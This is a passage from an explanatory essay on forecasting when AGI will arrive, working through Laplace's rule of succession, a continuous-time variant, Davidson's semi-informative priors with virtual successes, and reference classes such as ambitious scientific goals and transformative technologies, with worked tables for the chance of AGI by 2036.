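Davidson gives 83%, 91% and 99% as a reason to distrust the rule, since nobody's view of AGI should depend on whether they count in months or years. The figures for 2027–2036 are much closer together, because 70 years of failures have outweighed most of the difference between the starting assumptions. The choice of unit therefore has little effect on the answer in the running example, although it is still a flaw in principle. It would matter far more for a technology that people had been trying to build for only two or three years.

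### A rule that works in any unit

The figures in the last column level off as the trials get shorter. Sevilla and Erdil use this to fix the rule by letting the trials become infinitely short, following a suggestion from Neyman.

Suppose that a time *T* has passed without a success, and we want the chance of no success in a further time *t*. Divide *T* into *N* equal trials, all of them failures. The further time *t* then contains *Nt*/*T* trials of the same length. Laplace's rule gives the chance that all of those fail as well:

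(*N* + 1)/(*N* + *Nt*/*T* + 1)

Dividing the top and bottom by *N* gives

(1 + 1/*N*)/(1 + *t*/*T* + 1/*N*)

As *N* grows, 1/*N* shrinks to nothing, which leaves

chance of no success in a further time *t* = 1/(1 + *t*/*T*)

For AGI, *T* is 70 years and *t* is 10 years, so the chance of no success is 1/(1 + 1/7), or 87.5%, and the chance of AGI by the end of 2036 is 12.5%. Using months gives the same result, because *t*/*T* is 120/840, which is still 1/7. Ada and Byron would both get 1/2 for another decade without success. The astrophysicist Richard Gott's argument about how long things last leads to the same formula.

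The new rule makes the excessive optimism at the start worse. Shorter trials mean more trials in the first year, and the starting assumption is still that *p* could be anything from 0 to 1. A forecaster who applied the formula after a single day of work on AGI would put the chance of success within the next year at 365/366, or 99.7%. When *T* is zero, success within any period would be certain. Sevilla and Erdil warn against using the formula when the record is much shorter than the period to forecast.

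They also derived the formula another way. They looked for a prior over the rate of successes per unit of time that would stay the same if the unit changed, and found that the weight on each rate has to be proportional to 1 divided by that rate. This prior puts so much weight on very low rates that, with no successes on record, it gives a zero chance of success in any future period, the same useless answer as 0/*n*. To get a usable answer, they add one imaginary success to the record, which again gives 1/(1 + *t*/*T*). The formula is optimistic because the imaginary success makes very low rates unlikely, whatever the event. Sevilla and Erdil say that their rule therefore gives poor guidance when there is good reason to expect a long wait, unless the record is long enough to outweigh that assumption. For such cases they recommend a prior based on background knowledge, as in Davidson's approach.

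### When the plain rule is good enough

For most purposes there is little need to replace Laplace's rule with its continuous-time version. According to the website Entropic Thoughts, the two give nearly the same answer if the unit of time is short compared with the forecast period. In the running example, counting in years gives 12.3% and continuous time gives 12.5%.

The 50% start is harmless when it fairly describes what the forecaster believes. Somebody who has never dropped a drawing pin has no strong reason to expect it to land point up or on its side, so the rule gives sensible answers from the first drop. The 50% start is also harmless when the record is so long that the start hardly matters. If Laplace had put the chance of a missed sunrise on the first day at 1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 2, then after 1.8 million sunrises his estimate of the chance of a missed one the next day would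 have been lower by less than a tenth of one percent of its value.

AGI fits neither description. The assumption of even odds for 1957 was never reasonable, and 70 failures are too few to outweigh that starting assumption if the chance in the first year was really one in several hundred.

The rule is also unsuitable for periods much longer than the record. Zabell recalculates an example Keynes used. Given Laplace's 5,000 years of sunrises, the chance that the sun rises every day for the next 4,000 years is only 56%. Over an unlimited future, the chance of an unbroken run falls to zero. Applied to AGI, the rule makes eventual success certain, however long the failures go on, and so rules out the possibility that AGI cannot be built.

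Laplace thought the rule left out some of what an observer might know. After giving his odds on the sunrise, he wrote that they are "incomparably greater" for anyone who understands what causes the days and seasons. Price had also warned that such calculations assume "a previous total ignorance of nature". Augustus De Morgan, who popularised Laplace's work in Britain, called the rule's probabilities minimums that other knowledge could raise.

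De Morgan meant the probability that a pattern continues. For AGI the pattern is failure, so a minimum probability of continued failure is a maximum probability of success. Treating the 12% as a maximum is reasonable if the record is the only evidence, because a more realistic starting probability for 1956 would lower it. Other knowledge about AI can justify a higher estimate, but someone who counts from 1956 and gives a 50% chance of AGI by the end of 2036 needs evidence beyond the number of failed years.

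## Replacing the 50% start with a realistic one

Laplace's rule goes wrong for AGI because it gives the first year of work an even chance of success. Davidson keeps the rest of the method but lets the forecaster choose the first year's chance. After 70 years of failure, the chance of AGI by the end of 2036 is 5.6% if the forecaster chose 1 in 100 and 0.9% if they chose 1 in 1,000, compared with 12.3% under Laplace's rule.

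### The general formula

Laplace's rule amounts to adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, but the two numbers don't have to be equal. With one imaginary success and 99 imaginary failures, the first trial has a 1 in 100 chance. Davidson calls these virtual successes and virtual failures. He describes a forecaster's starting view with two numbers: the first-trial probability, written 1/*N*, and the number of virtual successes, *v*, which sets how fast failures lower the estimate. After *n* failures, the chance that the next trial succeeds is

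1/(*N* + *n*/*v*)

The formula comes from the beta distribution, a family of curves that can describe someone's beliefs about an unknown chance *p*. A beta distribution has two settings, *a* and *b*, and gives each value of *p* a weight proportional to

*p*^(*a* − 1) × (1 − *p*)^(*b* − 1)

The average of *p* with these weights is *a*/(*a* + *b*), the first-trial probability. As in Laplace's calculation, each failure multiplies every weight by 1 − *p*, which adds 1 to *b* and leaves *a* unchanged. So after *n* failures the average is *a*/(*a* + *b* + *n*), as if *a* were a count of successes and *b* a count of failures. Substituting *a* = *v* and *a* + *b* = *Nv* gives *v*/(*Nv* + *n*), the formula above.

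Laplace's rule is the case where *N* is 2 and *v* is 1. The Jeffreys prior has the same *N* but a *v* of one half.

When *v* is 1, forecasts for longer periods are simple too. The chance that the next *m* trials all fail is

(*N* + *n* − 1)/(*N* + *n*) × (*N* + *n*)/(*N* + *n* + 1) × … × (*N* + *n* + *m* − 2)/(*N* + *n* + *m* − 1)

Everything cancels except the first numerator and the last denominator, so

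chance of at least one success in the next *m* trials = *m*/(*N* + *n* + *m* − 1)

Before any failures, this reaches 50% when *m* is *N* − 1. Choosing 1/300 for the first year is therefore the same as saying in 1956 that AGI had even odds of arriving by 2255, 299 years later. After seventy failures, that date moves to 2395. Many people will find it easier to judge a waiting time than a yearly chance, and Davidson gives this as a practical reason for setting *v* to 1.

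The formula also gives the same forecast whether time is counted in years or months, as long as the forecaster adjusts *N* to the unit. A chance of 1/100 for the first year corresponds to 1/1,189 for the first month. After 840 failed months, the chance of success in the next 120 is 120/2,148, which equals the 10/179 calculated in years.

### The running example

With 70 failures and ten years to go, the chance of AGI by the end of 2036 is 10/(*N* + 79):

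| First-trial probability | 1957–1966, as seen from 1956 | 2027–2036, after 70 failures | Davidson's 2021 figure for 2021–2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 91% | 12.3% | 20% |
| 1/50 | 16.9% | 7.8% | 12% |
| 1/100 | 9.2% | 5.6% | 8.9% |
| 1/300 | 3.2% | 2.6% | 4.2% |
| 1/1000 | 1.0% | 0.9% | 1.5% |

Davidson counted 64 failures, with 16 years to go, which gives 16/(*N* + 79). The denominator is the same because past failures and remaining years add up to 80 in both cases. Before rounding, each new figure is therefore exactly 10/16 of the old one.

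As with Laplace's rule, the forecast falls almost entirely because less time is left. The six extra failures lower it by 0.4 percentage points for someone who started at 1/50, and by less than 0.05 points for someone who started at 1/300.

Davidson favoured first-trial probabilities between 1/1000 and 1/100, with 1/300 as his central choice, after comparing AGI with other technologies and hard problems. Within that range, the forecast for 2036 varies by a factor of six. He thought a first-trial probability above 1/50 or below 1/3000 would be hard to justify. Starting from 1/3000 gives a forecast of about 0.3% for 2036.

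### How fast failures should lower the estimate

To choose *v*, Davidson suggests imagining someone who gave AGI a 1 in 100 chance per year and asking what 50 or 100 years of failure should do to that estimate:

| Virtual successes | After 50 failures | After 100 failures |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1/600 | 1/1100 |
| 0.5 | 1/200 | 1/300 |
| 1 | 1/150 | 1/200 |
| 2 | 1/125 | 1/150 |
| 10 | 1/105 | 1/110 |

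If the true chance were 1 in 100 a year, 50 failures in a row would happen about 61% of the time. It would be odd for such an unsurprising result to cut the estimate to a sixth, as it does when *v* is 0.1. A hundred failures would happen only 37% of the time, which ought to lower the estimate further than from 1/100 to 1/110. Davidson finds the updates most reasonable when *v* is 1, followed by 0.5, and would be surprised if many people chose a value far outside 0.5 to 2.

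Extreme values of *v* also imply strange beliefs about how hard AGI is. If the starting chance is 1/100 and *v* is 0.1, more than half of the weight is on yearly chances below 1 in 10,000, and a small weight on very high chances keeps the average at 1 in 100. That would suit a problem known to be either easy or nearly hopeless, where a few failures reveal which it is. If *v* is 1, only about 1% of the weight is on chances below 1 in 10,000. If *v* is 10, 95% of the weight is between roughly 0.5% and 1.7% a year. Such confidence would make sense if AGI closely resembled many earlier projects that had all proved about equally hard. But the possible comparisons for AGI differ widely in difficulty, and AGI only loosely resembles any of them, so a low *v* is easier to defend than a high one.

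For the running example, the choice of *v* has these effects on the chance of AGI by the end of 2036:

| Virtual successes | 1/50 start | 1/100 start | 1/300 start | 1/1000 start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.3% | 1.2% | 1.0% | 0.6% |
| 0.5 | 4.9% | 3.9% | 2.2% | 0.9% |
| 1 | 7.8% | 5.6% | 2.6% | 0.9% |
| 2 | 10.9% | 7.1% | 2.9% | 1.0% |
| 10 | 16.1% | 8.9% | 3.2% | 1.0% |

Varying *v* from 0.5 to 2 changes the forecast by less than one percentage point if the first-trial probability is 1/300 or lower, but the choice still matters at 1/100 and above. Setting *v* too high and setting it too low aren't equally serious mistakes. As *v* grows, the forecast levels off at the value you would get by ignoring the failures, which is 9.6% for a 1/100 start, but the forecast falls towards zero as *v* does.

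The table somewhat exaggerates the difference, because people who change *v* may want to change *N* as well. Suppose a forecaster is sure only that in 1956 AGI had about even odds of arriving within a century. With *v* at 1, that belief implies a first-trial probability of about 1/100 and a forecast of 5.6%. With *v* at 0.5, it implies a first-trial probability of about 1/68 and a forecast of 4.5%, not the 3.9% in the table.

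### The start date matters less than before

Under Laplace's rule, moving the start date from 1956 to 2000 more than doubled the forecast. With a lower first-trial probability the effect shrinks. These figures all use one virtual success:

| Start date | Failures | 1/2 start | 1/50 start | 1/100 start | 1/300 start | 1/1000 start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 26 | 27.0% | 11.8% | 7.4% | 3.0% | 1.0% |
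| 1956 | 70 | 12.3% | 7.8% | 5.6% | 2.6% | 0.9% |
| 1945 | 81 | 10.9% | 7.1% | 5.3% | 2.6% | 0.9% |
| 1650 | 376 | 2.6% | 2.3% | 2.1% | 1.5% | 0.7% |
| 5000 BC, early years weighted | 209–290 | 3.3–4.5% | 2.9–3.7% | 2.5–3.1% | 1.7–1.9% | 0.8% |
| 5000 BC, unweighted | 7,025 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Davidson explains the pattern with a traveller who arrives in an unfamiliar country and sees no rain for ten days. If she began by giving rain a 1 in 2 chance each day, her estimate falls to 1 in 12. If she began at 1 in 50, because she had heard the place was a desert, it only falls to 1 in 60. She expected dry days, so she learns little from ten of them. With *v* at 1, it takes *N* failures to halve an estimate of 1/*N*. Seventy years without AGI more than halve a 1/50 estimate but lower a 1/1000 estimate by only about 7%. Adding or removing a few decades would change the 1/1000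 estimate even less.

When *v* is 1, the next trial's chance of success depends only on *N* + *n*, so a forecaster can include early failures in the starting probability. For example, Davidson's count based on French income per person gives 139 trials between 5000 BC and 1956, so starting in 5000 BC at 1/100 is the same as starting in 1956 at 1/239. Someone who thinks the distant past is weak evidence against AGI can keep the 1956 start and choose a somewhat larger *N*.

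The unweighted ancient start is the exception, because its 7,025 failures swamp any starting probability in the table.

### How much 70 failures prove

In *Report on Semi-Informative Priors*, a summary of his own work, Davidson concluded that the failure to build AGI by 2020 tended to rule out a chance above 15% by 2036 but could not justify one below 5%. Anyone who gave a figure like 1% was relying mainly on a belief that AGI would have looked very difficult before anybody tried to build it. Scaled from those sixteen years to the ten years left in the running example, the limits become roughly 9% and 3%. They are rules of thumb, since he drew them from several versions of the model.

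The upper limit is the easier one to accept. With a 1956 start and one virtual success, the probability of general AI in the next ten years can't exceed 12.5%, however high the first-trial probability. Even an optimist who used Laplace's rule in 1956 would now have to give 12.3%.

An optimist could keep the 50% start but learn more slowly from the failures. With ten virtual successes, the forecast for 2036 would still be 67%. But under that starting view, the chance of 70 straight failures was about 1 in 55 million, so nobody who held it should still trust it.

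A later start date is a more serious way to avoid a low forecast. Suppose someone thinks that only the very large neural networks of recent years ever had a chance, so they count from 2020 and give the first year a 1 in 10 chance. They then have only six failures to count, and their forecast is 40%. The record since 1956 can't refute them, because they think most of it is irrelevant.

The lower limit is more surprising, because seventy years of failure sounds like a strong reason to expect another decade of it. *N* and *n* must add up to 991 for the ten-year forecast to be as low as 1%. The record supplies only 70 of that, so the other 921 must come from the starting probability. A forecaster who started with Laplace's even odds would not get down to 1% until 2945, after 989 failed years.

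A sceptic who started at 1/1000 in 1956 would have given AGI a 1.0% chance in the first decade and thought 70 years of failure 93% likely. After those 70 years, the sceptic gives AGI a 0.9% chance in the next decade. The failures were expected and hardly changed the forecast, so they cannot be the main reason for it. The forecast may still be right, but defending it requires an argument that projects like AGI usually need many centuries, or evidence about the state of the technology, which the calculation leaves out.

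Some versions of the calculation do turn failure into a tiny probability. Setting *v* to 0.1 brings even Laplace's optimist down to 1.3%. But this optimist began by thinking AGI was probably either very easy or nearly impossible, with about a fifth of the weight on yearly chances below 1 in 10,000. The failures ruled out "very easy" and left the pessimism that was there from the start. The unweighted count from 5000 BC gives 0.1%, but it treats thousands of years without a computer as full attempts.

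The sceptic has a stronger case if AGI requires several separate achievements. In 2021, Davidson supposed that three remained, and that people had pursued each since 1956, starting with even odds. Laplace's rule gave each a 20% chance by 2036, so the chance of all three was 0.8% if they were independent. Despite the optimistic start, the same calculation now gives 12.3% for each and about 0.2% for all three.

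Past failures account for much of the low forecast here, but only under two strong assumptions. The first is that three requirements are still unmet, a claim about present AI that doesn't follow from the fact that AGI does not exist. The second is that the requirements are independent, so meeting some of them doesn't change the chance of meeting the rest. As Davidson points out, the answer would be the same if researchers had already met 997 of 1,000 original requirements. In practice, whatever helped with those would probably help with the last three. Even under these assumptions, the chance of meeting all three within the next hundred years is 20%, so the calculation supports doubt about the next decade much more than doubt about the century.

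All of these figures assume that the chance of success was the same in every trial. A reader commenting on Epoch AI's explanation of the method called this assumption worthless as a model of invention. The reader argued that early attempts at any invention have essentially no chance, and that success becomes likely only once people have the necessary knowledge and materials. For example, ancient Greek inventors could not have made an electric light bulb in hundreds of years of trying. Another reader replied that Thomas Edison tested thousands of plant materials as filaments, and that carbonised cotton would have worked even if he had tried it first. If he had never tried it, the thousandth material would have been no more promising than the tenth.

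The first reader answered that Edison's tests were a brief, late part of the light bulb's history, since working but impractical electric lamps existed decades earlier. That seems right, and AGI research since 1956 looks more like that whole history than like Edison's search for a filament. But the objection doesn't help a sceptic who relies on the record, because if the early attempts at AGI could not have succeeded, fewer than 70 of the failures are informative, and the record is weaker evidence against AGI arriving soon.

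## Finding a starting probability in reference classes

The first-trial probability affects the forecast more than any other input, and we can't determine it from the record of failures alone. Davidson therefore looked at how often and how quickly people have achieved comparable things.

### Turning a success rate into a first-trial probability

His procedure has three steps:

1. List several reference classes that AGI might belong to, each for a different reason.
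2. For each class, use data and judgement to estimate the first-trial probability, or at least to set an upper or lower limit on it.
3. Weight the results by how relevant each class is to AGI, either with a formula or informally.

Davidson illustrates the second step with made-up numbers. Suppose researchers solve 25% of hard computer science problems within 20 years, and AGI is such a problem. If the first-trial probability is 1/*N* and there is one virtual success, the chance of success in the first 20 years is 20/(*N* + 19). Setting this equal to 25% gives

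20/(*N* + 19) = 1/4

*N* + 19 = 80

*N* = 61

The first-trial probability is therefore 1/61.

The forecaster's estimate falls after every failure, so it has to start higher than 1/80, the result of dividing 25% by 20. An estimate that starts at 1/61 reaches 1/80 only in the twentieth year, after 19 failures.

The same steps work for any period. If the chance of success in the first *m* years is *q*, then

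*N* = *m*(1 − *q*)/*q* + 1

In the running example, a start of 1/61 gives a 7.1% chance of AGI by the end of 2036.

Two more invented examples give limits instead of estimates. If fewer than one technology per century automates as much work as AGI would, the chance of AGI in any one year should be below 1/100. If scientific fields quite often reach an ambitious milestone within a few decades, the chance of AGI in its first 50 years should be above 5%, which makes the first-trial probability at least 1/951. A forecaster then has to weigh these limits against the 1/61 estimate. Someone who thinks AGI is more like a large collection of hard problems than a single problem might give the 1/61 little weight and settle on a range from 1/1000 to 1/100.

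Davidson found no reference class that both closely resembled AGI and had good data. He chose his classes because he could get a number from each, not because they were the most relevant. He hoped that several weak arguments together would still narrow the range, but thought someone else could reasonably arrive at figures three or more times higher or lower than his.

### Ambitious goals of a scientific field

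Davidson gives the most weight to the class of ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field is explicitly trying to build. He calls a technology feasible if a large share of experts think it will eventually be possible and a reasonable share think it may be possible within a few decades. By that test, AGI belonged in the class when he wrote.

The ideal data would be the success rate of all fields with such goals. Davidson didn't have that, so in a supplement to his report, *Don’t rule out AGI in the first 100 years of trying*, he listed examples of how far research has advanced within a given time:

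| Starting point | End point | Years |
|---|---|---|
| 1930: strong nuclear force unknown | 1945: atomic bomb | 15 |
| 1927: role of DNA unknown | 1957: relationship between DNA, RNA and proteins understood | 30 |
| 1900: mostly folk remedies for infections | 1962: most of today's classes of antibiotics in use | 62 |
| 1900: no controlled, powered flight | 1969: Moon landing and jumbo jet | 69 |
| 1945: first general-purpose digital computer | 2015: over 3 billion internet users | 70 |
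| 1895: electron and atomic nucleus unknown | 1970: one theory of every fundamental force except gravity | 75 |
| 1880: electrification begins in the US and Britain | 1960: electrification complete | 80 |
| 1789: Lavoisier's list of chemical elements | 1871: Mendeleev's periodic table | 82 |
| 1927: role of DNA unknown | 2020: rapid DNA sequencing and gene editing | 93 |
| 1881: first solar panel | 2017: solar panels supply 2.6% of the world's electricity | 136 |
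| 1712: first commercial steam engine | 1860: steam supplies 80% of US power | 148 |

Counting DNA twice, with two different end points, makes 11 examples. The median is 75 years and the mean is 78.

Davidson drew a floor and two estimates from this class. For the floor, he argued that it would be overconfident to give a serious field less than a 3% chance of reaching a central goal within 100 years, or less than a 1% chance within 30. The formula turns these limits into 1/3234 and 1/2971, which he rounded to 1/3000. For the optimistic estimate, he assumed that AGI resembles the faster examples and has a 50% chance of arriving within 50 years, which gives about 1/50.

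His cautious estimate started from the whole list. If AGI took about as long as a typical example, the first-trial probability would be between 1/100 and 1/50. He considered several reasons to go lower. AGI may be harder than anything on the list. It may consist of thousands of specialised systems, and building them all could take more than a century. Fields that explore freely may succeed more often than fields with a fixed goal. Finally, he had picked the examples because they succeeded, and he divided the estimate by three for this reason alone. He settled on 1/300, which implies a 25% chance of AGI in the first 100 years and which he said felt roughly right.

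The spans in the table don't really measure how long it takes to reach a goal. Nobody in 1789 was trying to produce Mendeleev's table, and the engineers of 1712 weren't trying to supply 80% of the power of a country that didn't yet exist. Several spans also end at widespread use, whereas the running example is only about when somebody first builds AGI. Solar panels produced electricity in 1881, so by that standard their span would be zero.

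Some spans would be much longer with different start dates. One of Davidson's reviewers suggested measuring from the first idea of a technology to its realisation, for example from the ancient Greeks to the Wright brothers for flight. That span is over two thousand years, whereas the table measures flight from 1900. For computers, the span would be roughly a century, starting with Charles Babbage's designs of the 1830s. The table is good evidence that research can transform a subject within a lifetime, but much weaker evidence about how long a field needs to reach a target it set in advance.

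### Putting the failures back

The more serious problem is that the list contains only successes. It's like estimating how long people take to become famous musicians by interviewing famous musicians. Even accurate answers wouldn't help us estimate a beginner's chance of success.

A small experiment shows how much difference this makes. Six of the 11 examples took 75 years or less. If that were the success rate for ambitious goals, the formula would give a first-trial probability of about 1/64. Now add three goals that people pursued for more than 75 years without reaching them:

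- Fusion power: physicists began serious work on it around 1950, and no power station yet runs on it.
- Perpetual motion: inventors have proposed machines that run forever without fuel since at least the twelfth century, but the laws of thermodynamics rule them out.
- Turning lead into gold: alchemists tried for well over a thousand years. Physicists can now do it a few atoms at a time in a particle accelerator, at a cost far above the value of the gold.

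| Goals on the list | Reached within 75 years | First-trial probability | AGI by the end of 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson's examples | 6 of 11 | 1/64 | 7.0% |
| With fusion power | 6 of 12 | 1/76 | 6.5% |
| With all three failures | 6 of 14 | 1/101 | 5.6% |
| With 16 more failures | 6 of 30 | 1/301 | 2.6% |

Three failures lower the first-trial probability by more than a third. They are only a token sample, since people forget most failed projects and nobody knows how many there were. The last row is therefore calculated backwards from Davidson's cautious estimate. To get 1/300 from this list, a forecaster has to believe that it leaves out 19 comparable goals that nobody reached within 75 years. Getting 1/1000 takes 75 missing failures, and 1/3000 takes 235. A forecaster who finds it hard to judge a first-trial probability directly may find it easier to estimate how many such failures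 there have been.

The rate also depends on how we count. The table counts each goal as one case, however long people pursued it. If we count years of effort instead, the original list has 11 successes in 860 years, or about 1/78 a year. Including fusion lowers the rate to 1/85. Adding about 700 years for perpetual motion and 1,400 for alchemy lowers it to 1/276. Almost all of that last drop comes from centuries when only a few people were working on either goal, so it has the same flaw as counting unweighted years since 5000 BC as failed attempts at AGI.

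The fair test for including a goal in the class is whether well-informed people at the time thought it was achievable. Alchemy would pass that test for much of its history, as fusion does now. Isaac Newton and Robert Boyle both took alchemy seriously. Davidson's class contains goals that experts consider feasible, so it's reasonable to object that alchemy and perpetual motion don't belong in it. No physicist today thinks a perpetual motion machine is feasible, but we know that only because of what people learned after the attempts began. A forecaster who removes every goal that later turned out to be impossible is again choosing cases by their outcomes.

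*Don't rule out AGI in the first 100 years of trying* gives two reasons to think the bias is limited. First, a year counts as a trial only if a serious field keeps working on AGI, and people would probably abandon a hopeless project. Second, most experts consider AGI feasible, which makes it more like the successes. Alchemy is a counterexample to the first, because people kept at it for centuries. The second is stronger, since the human brain shows that general intelligence can exist, whereas nobody has seen a perpetual motion machine. But the brain doesn't show that software can match it at no greater cost, or how long that would take. The Sun likewise shows that fusion is possible, and engineers are still working on fusion power after more than 75 years.

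### Other technologies that people are trying to build

The main reason to give AGI a substantial chance is that a serious field is trying to build it. The same argument should give a substantial chance to other ambitious technologies that serious fields are trying to build. If the argument predicted far more breakthroughs than recent decades have produced, it would be flawed.

Davidson assumed that in 2020 scientists and engineers were trying to build about ten technologies that could transform society, and that an average of fewer than 0.5 of them would arrive in a ten-year period. Each would then have, on average, less than a 5% chance per decade. He therefore capped the first-trial probability at 1/100. When he assumed fewer than 0.25 arrivals instead, the cap fell to 1/300.

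These ceilings roughly follow if each of the ten technologies had 64 failed years behind it by the end of 2020, as AGI did. Each technology's chance of success in the next ten years is then 10/(*N* + 73), which is 5% when *N* is 127 and 2.5% when *N* is 327, close to his two figures. If the technologies were all new, the ceilings would be lower, at 1/191 and 1/391.

The ceiling depends heavily on how many technologies are on the list. With five, each could have a 10% chance per decade, and the ceiling would rise from 1/127 to 1/27. With 20, it would fall to 1/327. No rule determines whether two related projects count as one technology or two, or how much a technology has to change society to qualify.

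Another problem is that the ceiling applies to the average of the ten technologies, not to AGI in particular. If the other nine each had a 2% chance per decade, AGI could have a 32% chance and the expected number of arrivals would still be 0.5. Someone who thinks AGI is much closer than the other technologies can therefore accept the argument and still give AGI a probability above the ceiling. Davidson considers the check highly relevant in principle but has very little trust in the exact numbers.

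### Developments that transformed work and society

People often object that AGI would change the world too much to be realistic. Davidson uses a third reference class to quantify this objection, counting how often technology has transformed work and society. Davidson sees two good candidates: the Neolithic Revolution, when people took up farming, and the Industrial Revolution. AGI is only one of the developments that could cause the next transformation, so the chance of any such transformation in a given year should be an upper limit on the chance of AGI.

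Two transformations in about 10,000 years is one every 5,000 years. A first-trial probability of 1/5000 would put the chance of AGI by the end of 2036 at only 0.2%. But this assumes a transformation was as likely in a typical Stone Age year as it is today. Davidson assumes instead that the chance in any year is proportional to that year's technological progress. This raises the upper bound on the first-trial probability to 1/130, nearly 40 times as high.

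The weighted counts of early years give a rough check on that figure. They put the period from 5000 BC to 1956 at between 139 and 220 modern years, and the years to 2020 add another 64. Two transformations in 203 to 284 weighted years is one every 102 to 142 years. (The true total should be somewhat larger, because farming began before 5000 BC.)

One model gives some support for treating the years unequally. *From Neolithic Revolution to industrialization* (Chu and Xu, 2024) describes a society that moves from hunting and gathering to farming, and then to industry, as its population passes certain thresholds. If the population stops growing too early, the society stays at its current stage. In a model like this, a transition depends on how far a society has developed rather than on how many years have passed.

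However, two cases can't show which way of weighting the years is right. *The next technological revolution could come this century*, an online essay, considers a different assumption, that the wait for each revolution is shorter than the last by a constant factor. It concedes that two revolutions are too few to judge the fit even by eye, let alone test it statistically. They are also too few to test Davidson's assumption, even though it accounts for nearly all of the difference between 1/5000 and 1/130.

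The number of events is also disputable. Adding electricity and the computer gives four transformations instead of two and roughly doubles the ceiling. But if AGI would outdo even the Industrial Revolution, there may be no comparable events at all. Davidson acknowledges that possibility, and gives the class only moderate weight because it has so few examples.

"Transformative" also means something different here than in the previous class. Davidson allowed up to 0.5 arrivals a decade in that class, or one every 20 years, while a transformation in this one comes about once in 130 years of modern progress. If the ten technologies of 2020 were all as important as the Industrial Revolution, they would have to share the annual probability of 1/130, so each would get about 1/1300. That would make the chance of AGI by the end of 2036 about 0.7%. A forecaster who uses both classes should therefore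 define "transformative" for each one and keep the results separate.

### Forecasts from 0.3% to 8%

These are the forecasts for the running example, with one virtual success:

| Reference class | First-trial probability | AGI by the end of 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious goals of a scientific field | Floor: 1/3000 | At least 0.3% |
| | Cautious estimate: 1/300 | 2.6% |
| | Optimistic estimate: 1/50 | 7.8% |
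| Transformative technologies sought at the same time | Ceiling: 1/100 | At most 5.6% |
| | Stricter ceiling: 1/300 | At most 2.6% |
| Developments that transformed work and society | Ceiling: 1/130 | At most 4.8% |

The highest figure is 24 times the lowest, although every row uses the same 70 failures. The first-trial probabilities differ by a factor of 60, but the gap has narrowed because failures lower a high starting estimate more than a low one. With the record as of 2021, the same range was 0.5% to 12%.

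The two estimates that disagree most, 0.3% and 7.8%, both come from the ambitious goals of scientific fields, so choosing a class doesn't settle the forecast. Davidson chose the floor because he thought a lower figure would be overconfident. It isn't really a base rate, since no list of past projects shows that 3% of fields reach their goals within a century.

The classes also conflict, because the optimistic estimate of 1/50 is above the ceilings from both of the other classes. A forecaster who accepts either ceiling has to reject that estimate. With the two looser ceilings, the first-trial probability must be between 1/3000 and 1/130, and the forecast between 0.3% and 4.8%. Davidson's fourth class, notable mathematical conjectures, gives a probability of about 1/170 and a forecast of 4.0%, both within those ranges.

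### Why 1/300 is a judgement

Davidson's central estimate of 1/300 is also in the range, but the reference classes don't support it over the other values. Any value from 1/3000 to 1/300 satisfies the floor and all three ceilings.

The starting probability isn't an average of his estimates. The two from the most relevant class are 1/300 and 1/50. Averaging these probabilities gives 1/86 and a 6.1% forecast for 2036. Averaging their denominators gives 1/175 and a forecast of 3.9%, and the geometric mean, the square root of their product, gives 1/122 and a forecast of 5.0%. All three forecasts are well above the 2.6% that follows from 1/300. Each way of averaging is defensible, and the choice between them changes the forecast by more than two percentage points. The ceilings can't be included in an average, because a ceiling of 1/130 fits a true value of 1/140 as well as one of 1/10,000.

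Davidson says openly that he combined the classes informally, because he didn't find a precise formula useful. He leaned towards the upper part of his preferred range, and described his choice as about 1/300, "perhaps higher". As Epoch AI points out in its explanation of the method, the choice of reference classes makes a very large difference to the conclusions. (The explanation gives his best guess for the first-trial probability as 4%. That is a slip, since 4% was the forecast for 2036 that followed from 1/300.)

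The starting probability depends on several judgements made before any weighting. Davidson had to decide which classes to use, when each past effort began and ended, how many failures the list of successes leaves out, and how ambitious AGI is compared with those efforts. His reviewers suggested other classes, including hard business problems and ancient ambitions such as immortality, teleportation and flying to the Moon, the last of which people did achieve. Davidson didn't know what first-trial probabilities these classes would give.

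The reference classes still give some reason to choose a starting probability near 1/300. Starting at 1/10 would have given AGI an even chance of arriving within nine years, when nearly every success on Davidson's list took decades. Starting at 1/100,000 would give a serious field only a 0.1% chance of reaching its main goal in a century. The classes make values this extreme look unreasonable, but we can't use them to choose between 1/200 and 1/500, which give forecasts of 3.6% and 1.7%.

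Better data could narrow the range. Davidson suggests listing goals that were as central to their fields as AGI is to AI research, and counting how many of them the fields achieved. He also suggests collecting predictions from about 1850 to 1920 of technologies that seemed wildly ambitious at the time, and checking how many came true. The goals need to come from documents written before anyone knew the outcome, so that the list includes the failures.

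## Testing whether a reference class can be trusted

Davidson's reference classes give a chance of AGI by the end of 2036 anywhere from 0.3% to 7.8%, and we can't tell from the arithmetic which class to prefer. A forecaster can at least test a class on cases whose outcomes are known. Famous mathematical problems are good for this because people wrote them down long before anybody solved them. For a long time, such a problem had roughly a 1 in 169 chance of being solved in any given year. Then AI solved 32 of the 100 most-discussed problems during six months of 2026.

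### One case, many classes

The philosopher John Venn described the underlying difficulty, which philosophers call the reference class problem, in the nineteenth century. Suppose that living in Madeira harms nine out of ten Englishmen but helps nine out of ten people with tuberculosis. John Smith is an Englishman with tuberculosis, so our forecast of whether Madeira will harm or help him depends on which class we use.

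In the twentieth century, Hans Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class that has reliable statistics. For Smith, that would be English people with tuberculosis who moved to Madeira, if enough of them had gone. The advice doesn't work well for AGI, because the cases run out as the class narrows. Researchers in serious fields have tried to build many ambitious technologies, but AGI is perhaps the only one that would do nearly all mental work. The narrowest class contains only AGI, and its record is 0 out of 70.

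The reference class problem remains even if we treat probabilities as degrees of belief. Alan Hájek, who later reviewed Davidson's report, argued in a 2007 paper that the problem affects every major interpretation of probability, including this one. Doctors face it whenever they apply a trial result to one patient. Jonathan Fuller proposed that doctors treat such probabilities as their confidence about the individual. *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (Devanesan 2023) replies that this misses the main difficulty, which is deciding which facts about the patient should set that confidence. Similarly, someone who calls 2.6% their degree of belief still has to explain why ambitious scientific goals are the right reference class.

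The reference class problem is easier for people who make many predictions at once. Roth and Tolbert (2025) argue in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* that statistical methods can then reduce the problem efficiently, but can't solve it for an individual case. A life insurer with a million customers can check its predictions against many deaths, while a forecaster of AGI has only one prediction to check and may have to wait decades to do so.

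### The objection that no class fits

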